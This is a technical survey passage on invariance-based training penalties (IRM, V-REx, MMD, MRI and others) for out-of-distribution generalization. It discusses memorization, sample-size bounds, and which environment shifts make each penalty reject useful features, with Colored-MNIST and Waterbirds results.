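Another experiment tested the idea on Waterbirds. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into 512 features, and a random layer mapped these to between 50 and 2,500 features. A logistic regression then classified the bird, with a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates (the share of waterbirds classified as landbirds) between water and land backgrounds. This fairness penalty differs from IRM's but also discourages reliance on the background. The penalty reduced the gap until the model began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features, and had no effect beyond that. With the two-stage method, it reduced the gap by 20% on average at every size.

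Both stages of this experiment used the whole training set because the smallest groups had too few images to split. The result supports keeping the second stage small but does not test whether held-out data are necessary.

Wald and colleagues noted the similarity to last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022. This method keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final linear layer, as ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov did on Waterbirds. Such methods assume the network has already learned the invariant features, even if its original final layer gave them little weight. A final layer with hundreds of inputs can itself memorize a small dataset, so refitting it protects less against memorization than a second stage with only two fitted parameters.

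Bayat and colleagues use held-out predictions without environment labels. They train two networks on random halves of the data and use each to predict the half it has not seen. While training the final network, they add the logarithm of these held-out probabilities to its scores. If the held-out prediction was right, the example's loss falls and it has less influence. If it was wrong, the loss rises, and memorizing the example no longer hides the error. Without group labels in training or tuning, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, a set of face photographs. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the gain was only 0.9 points. The method relies on held-out errors being exceptions to a spurious correlation. With labels as noisy as Colored-MNIST's, many errors would instead come from wrong labels.

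### Keeping the network from memorizing

Another approach leaves the penalty where it is and limits how closely the network can fit the data. Lin and colleagues tried this on 10,000 Colored-MNIST images, using stronger weight decay and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the data.

| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | none | 95.2% | 21.8% |
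| IRMv1 | 0.001 | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1, early stopping | 0.001 | 84.2% | 41.9% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| IRMv1, early stopping | 0.01 | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | 66.7% | 66.4% |

A network that uses only digit and colour can reach at most 85% average training accuracy, so the 95.2% in the first row requires memorization. Weight decay reduced memorization but also stopped the network from learning the digits, and at the strongest setting the network performed at chance.

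Bayesian IRM, Lin and colleagues' remedy, replaces the single classifier on top of the features with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment. The penalty is the amount by which an environment's own distribution fits that environment's labels better than the shared distribution does. If the features are invariant, the distributions converge as the data grow, and the penalty goes to zero. To save time, the algorithm approximates each environment's distribution by taking one gradient step from the shared one. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for a small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

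With only 5,000 Colored-MNIST images, Bayesian IRM kept 60.0% test accuracy, compared with 26.2% for IRMv1. Part of this advantage comes from handling sampling noise rather than from handling memorization. In a linear regression with four inputs and 500 examples, which the model could not memorize, Bayesian IRM had a test error of 3.9, compared with 13.8 for IRMv1 and 1.0 for a model without the spurious inputs.

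The proof that the penalty vanishes for invariant features does not show that it stays positive for others. Bayesian IRM places a distribution only on the classifier, and the features are a single fitted function. If the features encode the memorized labels with large values, almost every plausible classifier predicts the training labels correctly, and both terms of the penalty are close to zero. The method therefore depends on training not reaching such features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* also reports a smaller gain in its ResNet-18 tests, where Bayesian IRM averaged 68.8% over four image datasets and IRMv1 averaged 68.2%.

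### Limiting the number of features

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proposed limiting the size of the model throughout training. The paper analyzed a linear regression in which the learner can keep or drop each invariant feature, spurious feature and random noise input. If these inputs outnumber the training examples, a model that keeps them all brings the IRM objective to zero. If the spurious and random inputs alone outnumber the examples, a model with no invariant features also brings it to zero. Neither result depends on how the environments differ.

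If the learner may instead keep no more features than there are invariant ones, and has many more examples than features in use, the model cannot fit the noise, so the measured penalty is close to the true one. A small set that includes spurious features then has a higher objective than the invariant features do, provided the noise in the spurious features varies between environments. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

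Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof confused sample averages with averages over the distribution. In their corrected theorem, the required number of examples is still logarithmic in the total number of features but is polynomial in the number of invariant features.

Zhou and colleagues train a network while learning which of its weights to switch off. On 50,000 Colored-MNIST images, IRMv1's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 60.2% as the layers widened from 160 to 640 units, while the accuracy of the sparse version, with some weights switched off, rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. They also trained a small network to predict the colour from the 640-unit representations. It was correct on 89% of test images for IRMv1 and 50%, the chance rate, for the sparse version. Pruning after training is riskier, because a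 network that has memorized its data may already have dropped the invariant features. On images of objects with coloured backgrounds, pruning an IRMv1 network after training gave 58.4% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for IRMv1 alone and 87.4% for pruning during training.

Du and Banerjee pointed out that removing weights throughout the network leaves the last layer dense, so it does not select features as the theorem describes. Their method restricts the last layer, keeping only its largest weights after each gradient step. On images that combine an object with a digit, it reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for the whole-network method and 52.9% for IRMv1. It added 4% to ERM's training time, while the whole-network method added 23%. On a ten-class version of Colored-MNIST, the whole-network method was more accurate, at 65.2% against 63.0%.

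The theory explains these gains only loosely. In the object-and-digit experiment, both sparse methods kept 88% of the weights they could remove, but the theorem allows no more features than there are invariant ones.

### Extrapolating the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* changes the penalty itself. IRMv1 averages the derivative over an environment and then squares it. The new penalty squares each example's derivative first and then averages:

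$$J_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\big(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\varphi(x),y)\big)^2\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This average is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the $J_e$ is the penalty for a mixture of environments. Allowing negative weights extends the mixtures beyond the training environments, to imitate ones that nobody has sampled. One version penalizes the worst such mixture, and another adds the variance of $J_e$ between environments.

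The approach is meant for training environments that are too alike. In a linear regression with ten weights, the worst-mixture version cut the error in the invariant weights by up to 72% relative to IRMv1. With ResNet-18 on the four image datasets, average accuracy was 69.3% for the variance version, 68.2% for IRMv1 and 68.0% for the worst-mixture version. On Colored-MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty on the training data came close to zero in the last 50 epochs, while the new versions kept it higher and had better test accuracy.

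The new penalty does not remove the incentive to memorize. With squared loss, each example contributes $\big((f(x)-y)\,f(x)\big)^2$, which is zero when the network outputs the training label. For the invariant predictor $0.5\,X_1$ on the original Colored-MNIST, the contribution is 0.0625 when the digit matches the label and 0.5625 when it does not, which averages to $J_e = 0.19$ in every environment. The original IRMv1 penalty is zero for both the invariant predictor and a network that has memorized the data, but the new penalty is lower for the memorizing network.

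## How much data is needed, compared with ordinary training?

Even when a model is too small to memorize its training data, invariance-based training has to estimate the penalty from a finite sample. ERM also has to estimate its average loss from a finite sample, but a small error there does little harm, while a small error in an equality constraint can rule out every useful predictor.

### What sampling noise does to the hard constraint

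Kamath and colleagues illustrated this in the two-bit model with three training environments, $(\alpha,\beta)=(0.25,0.1)$, $(0.25,0.2)$ and $(0.25,0.3)$. Exact IRM and scalar IRM both find the invariant predictor from these environments. To imitate a finite sample, they then moved each number by at most 0.005, to $(0.245,0.105)$, $(0.255,0.195)$ and $(0.251,0.302)$. After this change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the scalar constraint. Errors of this size are ordinary, since an estimate of $\alpha$ from 7,500 examples has a standard error of 0.005.

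Exact IRM fails because the expected label given the digit bit, $1-2\alpha$, now varies across environments (0.51, 0.49 and 0.498). Any difference violates the constraint, so two environments are enough to cause this failure.

Scalar IRM gives one equation per environment. An odd predictor has two unknowns, the output $a$ when both bits are $+1$ and the output $b$ when only the digit bit is $+1$. If $\alpha$ is the same in all three environments, any two of the equations imply the third. After the change, $\alpha$ differs between environments and this no longer holds, so the only odd solution is $a=b=0$. Predictors that are not odd do not help here. With only the first two altered environments, one nonzero odd solution remains, but it has $a=0.315$ and $b=0.478$ instead of 0.5 for both.

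### Why the penalty weight should grow with the sample

IRMv1 tolerates small violations. In the altered environments, its solution stays close to the original for small $\lambda$, then jumps to the zero predictor as $\lambda$ increases.

For the invariant predictor $0.5\,X_1$, the measured derivative in each environment is the measured $\alpha$ minus 0.25. Across the three altered environments, the squares of these derivatives sum to 0.000051, and the invariant predictor's total loss is 0.374 lower than the zero predictor's. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300.

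With $n$ examples per environment, the invariant predictor's measured penalty averages about $0.19/n$, and its loss is 0.125 below the zero predictor's. IRMv1 therefore ranks it above the zero predictor only while the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below about $0.67\,n$. But in the original Colored-MNIST, $\lambda$ must exceed about 87 for IRMv1 to rank the invariant predictor above ERM's.

Kamath and colleagues therefore suggested increasing $\lambda$ with the sample size, but did not specify the rate. In this example, any rate slower than $n$ is enough, because the penalty due to noise then shrinks to zero while the penalty on any predictor that truly violates the constraint keeps growing. They also proposed relaxing exact IRM so that the shared classifier only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss in each environment, but left open how to implement this.

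### Bounds for a relaxed constraint

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues put a tolerance into the scalar constraint. Their version minimizes the average training loss subject to

$$R'(\varphi)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}}\pi^e\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|^2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^e$ is the share of training examples that come from environment $e$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $\lambda$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a heavier penalty. Squaring a sample average overestimates the square of the true average, so they estimate $R'$ by pairing up the examples in each environment, multiplying the two derivatives in each pair and averaging the products.

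Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class $\mathcal H$ of predictors, with every loss at most $L$ and every example's derivative at most $L'$ in size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest loss in the class if the total number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

For relaxed IRM, the corresponding number is

$$\max\Big\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\Big\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

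where $\kappa$ is the distance from $\varepsilon$ to the nearest value of $R'$ in the class. The extra term is there because the sample has to put every predictor on the correct side of the tolerance.

The extra term can make the IRM bound more than 1,000 times larger than the ERM bound. With 1,000 candidate predictors whose outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, $\nu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the ERM bound is about 3.4 million examples. In the original Colored-MNIST, ERM's predictor has $R'\approx0.0018$, so a tolerance that admits the invariant predictor and excludes ERM's has $\kappa$ of at most 0.0009. The IRM bound is then at least 3.6 billion examples.

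Such bounds are very loose. About 220 examples per environment are enough to put the derivative of ERM's predictor two standard errors from zero. In the failing version, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta$ of 0.2 and 0.25, the same test needs about 260,000 examples per environment because the derivative is only 0.0013. How much the environments differ therefore matters at least as much as the number of examples.

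The bounds depend on model complexity through $\log|\mathcal H|$. For an infinite class with $k$ adjustable parameters, this term becomes roughly $k$, so the bounds guarantee nothing for networks with more parameters than examples, which is where memorization occurs.

### When only the input distribution shifts

If the expected label given the whole input is the same in every environment, as it is with fully informative invariant features, ERM and IRM have the same target, $\mathbb E[Y\mid X]$.

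The bound for IRM then improves, because IRM no longer has to classify every predictor correctly from the sample. The target only has to pass the measured constraint. IRM then picks a predictor whose measured loss is no higher than the target's, and the usual argument for ERM completes the proof. The number of examples needed to check one predictor does not depend on the size of the class, so for a large class the two bounds differ only by a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, and neither method has a clear advantage.

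### When spurious features carry information about the noise

Next, Ahuja and colleagues considered labels of the form

$$Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\eta,$$

where $Z_1$ holds the invariant features and the noise $\eta$ is independent of them. The input is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and spurious features $Z_2$, which may be correlated with $\eta$. This happens when the label causes $Z_2$, or when a hidden variable (a confounder) affects both $Z_2$ and the label.

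ERM is then biased however much data it has. Suppose $Y=X_1+\eta$ and $X_2=Y+N$, where $\eta$ and $N$ are independent and have variance 1. The difference $X_2-X_1$ equals $\eta+N$, so the best estimate of $\eta$ is half this difference, and the best predictor of $Y$ is $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ instead of the target, $X_1$. In general, the gradient of the pooled loss at the target is a weighted average of the correlations between the input and the noise. It is zero only if the correlations in different environments cancel, which has probability zero if the environments' shares of the data are random.

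For IRM, they proved that if the total number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

every solution with measured tolerance $\varepsilon/2$ has weights within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the target's, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving that distance therefore takes 16 times as much data.

The proof makes no use of the training loss. Let $u$ be the difference between a predictor's weights $\varphi$ and the target's. The derivative in environment $e$ is proportional to

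$$\varphi\cdot(\Sigma^e u-c^e),\qquad \Sigma^e=\mathbb E_e[XX^\top],\quad c^e=\mathbb E_e[X\eta].$$

If the environments are diverse enough, the vectors $\Sigma^eu-c^e$ span the whole input space whenever $u$ is not small. A predictor with a small penalty must then have either a small $u$ or weights close to zero. Ahuja and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that no candidate has weights near zero. This assumption excludes the zero predictor, which is selected because of sampling noise in the example of Kamath and colleagues.

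The diversity condition is also too strict as written. It requires the spread of these vectors to stay above a fixed constant for every $u$ of length at least $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Because $c^e$ has no component along the target's weights, the vectors shrink with $u$ in that direction, so for a fixed set of environments the condition fails once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Letting the required spread shrink in proportion to the length of $u$ fixes this, and the distance is still of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

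With $d$ inputs, the condition needs more than $2d-1$ environments. The result extends to labels that are degree-$p$ polynomials in the invariant features if each product of up to $p$ inputs is treated as a separate input. The number of environments needed then grows like $d^p$. With ten inputs and $p=2$, there are 65 single inputs and distinct products, so the condition needs more than 129 environments. The paper counts $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ separately, but its diversity condition cannot hold with duplicates. The features must still be mixed linearly.

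### What the experiments found

Ahuja and colleagues tested four versions of Colored-MNIST with different amounts of data. The first is the clean-label variant described earlier, in which only the input distribution shifts. The second is the original task, in which the label determines the colour. In the third, the colour indicates, with some errors, whether the label was flipped, so the flip is a confounder. In the fourth, the colour follows the label for 80% of images and the flip for the rest. The table gives test error for the first three, averaged over ten trials.

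| Training images | Inputs shift: ERM | IRM | Label causes colour: ERM | IRM | Confounded: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 28.9% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 69.9% | 49.6% | 67.3% | 47.0% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% | 67.6% | 44.9% |

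When only the inputs shift, ERM and IRM each have the lower error at some sample sizes, as the theory predicts. When the label causes the colour or a confounder is present, more data barely helps ERM, while IRM improves steadily but has no advantage at 5,000 images or fewer. Even with 60,000 images, IRM's error in the confounded version is only a little better than guessing. On the hybrid version with 60,000 images, the error was 59.7% for ERM and 32.8% for IRM. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was chosen by performance on held-out training data, but only from values between 10,000 and 100,000, so a model with little or no penalty could not be selected.

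Their linear regressions fit the theory less well. With ten inputs and a label that causes some of them, the squared distance from the target weights levelled off at about 0.77 for ERM and, between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, at about 0.54 for IRM. IRM probably levelled off because they used two environments, while the theorem needs more than 19, and tried no $\lambda$ above 0.1. In the confounded regression, IRM was much closer to the target with 50 examples, but both methods had a squared distance of 0.07 with 2,000, because ERM's bias there is very small.

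### Dropping the diversity condition

Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, asked what one can guarantee without assuming diverse environments. They assumed that the variables follow linear causal equations and that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same collection. (Parulekar and Shakkottai had found an error in the first proof of the theorem above, which Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected.)

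They treat each predictor as a yes-or-no test of whether the gradient of the loss in an environment is at most $\varepsilon$. With $d$ variables, the squared gradient is a weighted sum of about $d^4$ products of covariances, so the test checks which side of a flat boundary the environment lies on in a space of about $d^4$ dimensions. Standard learning theory then applies, with environments as the examples. With on the order of $d^4/\delta'$ training environments, predictors that are approximately invariant in training remain so in a new environment with probability at least $1-\delta'$. Each environment needs roughly $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ data points, and the guarantee bounds the gradient by $2\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon$.

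One of their examples shows why the guarantee has to be probabilistic. In a chain of $d$ variables, the first is always 1, and each later one copies its predecessor or, with probability ½, is set to 0. The target depends on the last variable. Unless every link is intact, the last variable is 0 and the first appears to be an invariant predictor. Every link is intact in only one environment in $2^{d-1}$, or about one in 500,000 for $d=20$. Ruling out the first variable can therefore take a number of environments exponential in $d$, but relying on it is wrong only in those same rare environments.

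The guarantee is limited because it concerns invariance and not loss, so even the zero predictor passes every test. The bound is also large, on the order of 100,000 environments for ten variables and $\delta'=0.1$. In a simulation with seven variables, however, most sets of variables that were approximately invariant across 3 to 20 environments remained so in most new environments. Fewer did when the new environments came from a different collection, in which the causal effects changed sign at random.

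### Very small samples and lower bounds

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) studies ERM with a penalty on the size of the predictor, not an invariance penalty. It bounds the gap between test and training loss by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the amount of data and the penalty weight grow, which suggests that small samples need stronger regularization. The second measures the distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data does not reduce it.

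The first term is wrong. It depends on a stability constant $\beta$, the most that replacing one environment can change the average training loss. When the proof switches from an average to a sum, it rescales the error but not $\beta$. Suppose there are 100 environments with one example each, and each loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then $\beta=0.01$, and the theorem implies that with 95% probability the average training loss is within about 0.001 of its expected value, but the standard deviation of that average is 0.05.

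The second term is correct but often uninformative. For the original Colored-MNIST, with classification error as the loss, it is about 1.6, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The paper therefore does not establish the small-sample guarantee posed as a question in its title.

The bounds of Ahuja and colleagues are upper bounds, which show how much data is enough, so they do not prove that IRM needs more data than ERM. Lower bounds, which show how much data any method must have, are rarer. Zheng cites one by Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), who used it to explain why specialized methods often fail to beat ERM on standard benchmarks. It assumes unlimited data from each environment, so it concerns the number of environments, not the number of examples.

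## Which kinds of difference between environments break which penalties?

Sampling noise makes a good feature look slightly unstable. In real data, the feature's relation to the label may also differ between environments, and a penalty can then exclude the feature no matter how many examples there are. Which penalties do this depends on how the environments differ, because each penalty discourages variation in a different quantity.

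IRM holds fixed the expected label given the representation across environments, and V-REx holds fixed the risk. MMD holds fixed the distribution of the representation, and CORAL its covariance. Conditional MMD (C-MMD), a variant of MMD, holds fixed the distribution of the representation among examples with the same label.

In the original Colored-MNIST, all of these quantities are constant for the digit because only the colour's reliability varies. The benchmark therefore cannot show which penalties would reject the digit under other shifts. It does expose a weakness of MMD, which accepts a representation that keeps only colour because red and green are equally common in both training environments.

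### Shifts in the inputs and in the label frequencies

Suppose the digit bit is $+1$ in 50% of the images in one environment and 80% in another, and the label matches the digit 75% of the time in both. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given the input does not. When the digit bit is $+1$, the expected label is 0.5 in both environments, so IRM accepts the digit. MMD rejects it because its frequency has changed. C-MMD also rejects it, because among images with label $+1$, the share with digit bit $+1$ is 75% in the first environment and 92% in the second.

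Suppose instead that the label is $+1$ in 50% of the images in one environment and 80% in the other, and the digit matches the label 75% of the time for either label. This is label shift. C-MMD accepts the digit, but IRM rejects it because the expected label given the digit bit $+1$ is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second.

V-REx accepts the predictor $0.5\,X_1$ in both cases because its loss is 0.375 everywhere. This depends on the label being equally hard to predict for both values of the digit bit. If the label disagreed with the digit 5% of the time when the digit bit is $+1$ and 25% of the time when it is $-1$, covariate shift would lower the error rate from 15% to 9%, and V-REx would penalize the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal risks under all interventions on the inputs identify how the label depends on its causes,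 but the proof excludes such cases by assuming that the best achievable loss is the same for every input.

They also compared the methods on versions of Colored-MNIST in which the frequency of labels, digits or shades of colour varied along with the colour's reliability. V-REx did better than IRM in every version, but neither was dependable. Under strong imbalance, none of 340 random settings for IRM beat chance, and V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its runs on the three versions.

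Label frequencies and inputs can also shift together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyzes this combination and cites criticism that assuming only one of the two shifts is insufficient for common tasks. In the two-bit example, a combined shift changes both the distribution of the label given the digit and that of the digit given the label. The odds ratio between digit and label remains 9, because reweighting images by digit and by label cancels out of it, but none of the penalties above measures that ratio.

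### When the noise differs

Label noise affects classification and regression differently. Suppose that in Colored-MNIST, 10% of the labels disagree with the digit in the first training environment and 25% in the second. The expected label given the digit bit $+1$ is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so IRM rejects the digit. V-REx also rejects it, because predicting from the digit gives error rates of 10% and 25%.

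The penalty may then favor a worse feature. If the colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, the predictor $0.6\,X_2$, which uses only colour, satisfies the exact IRM constraint and has the same risk in both. Exact IRM and V-REx with a very large penalty weight both return this predictor. If the correlation reverses at test time, this predictor is right only 20% of the time.

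In regression, the noise variance can differ between environments while the conditional mean stays the same. Let $Y=X_1+\eta$, where $X_1$ has variance 1 and the independent noise $\eta$ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The expected label given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both, so the true predictor incurs no IRM penalty. Its mean squared errors are 1 and 4, so V-REx penalizes it.

V-REx can go further wrong if the input includes an effect of the label. Let $X_2=Y+N$, where $N$ is independent noise with variance 1. The predictor $(1-v)X_1+vX_2$ has mean squared error

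$$(1-v)^2\sigma_e^2+v^2,$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of $\eta$. The two errors differ by $3(1-v)^2$. ERM chooses $v=0.71$, and as the V-REx penalty grows, $v$ rises towards 1, where the model uses only $X_2$. IRM rules out $X_2$, because its best weight alongside $X_1$ is ½ in one environment and ⅘ in the other. No linear combination that includes it passes either. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, IRM likewise succeeded and V-REx did poorly when the noise varied between environments.

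The two examples differ because flipping more $\pm 1$ labels moves their average towards zero, whereas adding symmetric noise to a number doesn't change its average.

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues proposed requiring a predictor to be calibrated in every environment. In classification, this requirement behaves like IRM, because a calibrated predictor's outputs mean the same thing in every environment. Their regression version also predicts the label's variance, so it would reject the true predictor in the example above. They assumed that there are no hidden variables and that the environment does not affect the label directly, which excludes both noise examples.

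The table shows whether a useful feature, such as the digit, keeps each quantity constant. In the rows about spurious features, everything else stays the same.

| What differs between environments | Expected label given the feature (IRM) | Risk (V-REx) | Distribution of the feature (MMD, CORAL) | Feature given the label (C-MMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reliably the label causes a spurious feature | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
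| How strongly a hidden cause of the label affects a spurious feature | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Frequency of the useful feature's values | Constant | Constant if all values are equally hard | Changes | Changes |
| Label frequency, when the label causes the feature | Changes | Constant if all labels are equally hard | Changes | Constant |
| Rate of flipped labels | Changes | Changes | Constant | Changes |
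| Variance of regression noise | Constant | Changes | Constant | Changes |
| Distribution of a hidden cause of both the useful feature and the label | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

A "constant" entry means only that the penalty accepts the useful feature. It may accept a spurious one as well, as MMD accepts colour.

### Holding the prediction fixed given the label

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya proposed a reciprocal version of IRM, which they called MRI. IRM requires that the expected label given the prediction be the same in every environment. MRI requires that the expected prediction given the label be the same:

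$$\mathbb E_{e_1}[f(X)\mid Y=y]=\mathbb E_{e_2}[f(X)\mid Y=y].$$

MRI changes the labels slightly instead of the predictions and requires that the loss change by the same amount in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, allows only label changes proportional to the label itself, so it requires only that $\mathbb E[f(X)Y]$ be equal across environments.

MRI-v1 repairs the failure of scalar IRM in the two-bit model. With $\alpha=0.1$ and colour flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, the predictor $f=uX_1+vX_2$ has

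$$\mathbb E[fY]=0.8u+0.6v\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb E[fY]=0.8u+0.5v$$

in the two environments. These are equal only if $v=0$, and the lowest loss is then at $u=0.8$, the invariant predictor.

For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya proved that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature when there are more than $d_s$ environments and the averages of $z_{sp}Y$ are in general position. IRM has the same threshold in the linear-Gaussian model, but the MRI-v1 result does not require Gaussian features. The MRI-v1 condition is also linear in the predictor's weights, so with a convex loss there is a single minimum, whereas the IRMv1 constraints allow several separate solutions.

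*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* tests both methods on images. In its shape-texture dataset, each image combines a coarse wave and a fine wave, and the label is either an orientation or the half of the circle that the orientation falls in. The coarse wave is given the label's orientation 75% of the time and a random one otherwise. The fine wave is given the label's orientation 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 0% of the time at test. The paper also uses the original Colored-MNIST and a version in which 10% of labels disagree with the digit and the colour is wrong 0% and 20% of the time in the two training environments. It reports these test losses, where the oracle is ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation.

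| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-texture regression | 1.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Shape-texture classification | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Colored-MNIST, original | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Colored-MNIST, 10% label noise | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The experiments trained both penalties with an optimizer that adjusts the weight on each constraint as training proceeds. With a fixed penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the zero predictor. On the last task, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had nearly the same accuracy, 91% and 90%, so the difference appears only in the loss. This fits the two-bit analysis, in which the misleading predictor is underconfident but gets the same labels right.

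MRI assumes that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features do not change between environments, a stronger assumption than IRM's. If the digit's flip rate is 0.1 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, $\mathbb E[X_1Y]$ is 0.8 and 0.5, and MRI-v1 rejects the digit, as IRM does. In the regression example, $\mathbb E[X_1\mid Y]$ is $0.5Y$ in one environment and $0.2Y$ in the other, so the full MRI principle rejects the true predictor. MRI-v1 excludes $X_2$ and accepts the true predictor, since $\mathbb E[X_1Y]=1$ in both environments. But if the variance of $X_1$ also changed, MRI-v1 would reject the true predictor too. Neither MRI-v1 nor IRMv1 did significantly better than ERM on two sets of photographs whose environments share little support.

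### Why no fixed condition suits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) proved in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition is right for all the common relations between a spurious attribute and the label. Their conditions can also use the attribute, such as the colour of each image, if someone has recorded it.

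In Colored-MNIST with $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.1$, digit and colour agree in 70% of images when the label causes the colour. A rule requiring the representation to be independent of colour would therefore reject the digit. Digit and colour are independent given the label, so the rule has to compare images with the same label.

In the confounded version of Ahuja and colleagues, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped. It is green for 90% of the flipped images and 10% of the others. The flips do not depend on the digit, so digit and colour are independent. But among images with label $+1$, those with digit bit $-1$ are the flipped ones, so 90% of them are green, compared with 10% of the rest. Digit and colour are therefore dependent given the label, and the condition that was right when the label caused the colour now rules out the digit.

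Kaur and colleagues considered two further cases. In one, the attribute is independent of the label, as when each environment rotates its images by a different angle. In the other, the correlation comes from selection, because both the attribute and the label affect which images enter the dataset. They listed the conditions that the label's causes satisfy in each case, and none holds in all four. The three cases without selection share only one condition, that the causes have the same distribution in every environment. That condition fails under selection and whenever environments contain different mixtures of objects.

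However, the theorem is worded too broadly. Its argument applies to conditions that relate the representation to an attribute or an environment, such as those behind MMD and C-MMD, but not to IRM's condition. The setup assumes that the label's distribution given its causes never changes, so IRM's condition holds for the right features in all four cases. It fails for those features only when that distribution changes, as in the examples of label shift and flipped labels.

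The CACM method takes the relation between each attribute and the label as an input and applies the penalty that suits that relation. The tests used MNIST images with a colour that depends on the label, with rotation, and with both. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| V-REx | 30.3% | 62.1% | 23.3% |
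| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM had an advantage over the standard versions of the other methods because it used the recorded colour of each image, but it was still barely better than guessing when both attributes shifted. C-MMD's poor result when only colour shifted shows that a penalty can fail even when its condition accepts the digit and rejects colour.

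A cleaner comparison varied only the variables that independence was conditioned on. On photographs of toys in which lighting depended on the label, making the representation independent of lighting gave 72.7% accuracy. Requiring independence only among images with the same label gave 79.7%, and only among images with the same label and environment gave 85.4%. Conditioning on environment helped because the environments contained different toys. On coloured digits, where every environment had the same mixture of digits, it added only 0.7 points.

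*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) had also found that the right condition depends on the true causal structure, which is hard to learn from the data. Kaur and colleagues gave tests that distinguish the possible structures if every attribute is recorded and the causes have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, a person has to specify the structure.

### Shifts that change everything at once

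A hidden variable that affects both the useful features and the label can break all the conditions in the table. Suppose $X=U+N$ and $Y=X-3U$, where the hidden variable $U$ is constant within each environment and $N$ is independent noise with mean zero. Within each environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. But if $U$ differs widely between environments, a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of about $-2$. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of reversal and found that IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO learned the wrong direction, much as ERM did.

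They proposed giving the model information about the environment, such as the mean and spread of the inputs, instead of hiding that information. In the example, the mean of $X$ in an environment equals $U$, so $Y$ is $X$ minus three times that mean. This also works in a new environment if one has a batch of unlabelled inputs from it. They also recommended adding proxies, which are observed variables that carry information about the hidden one.

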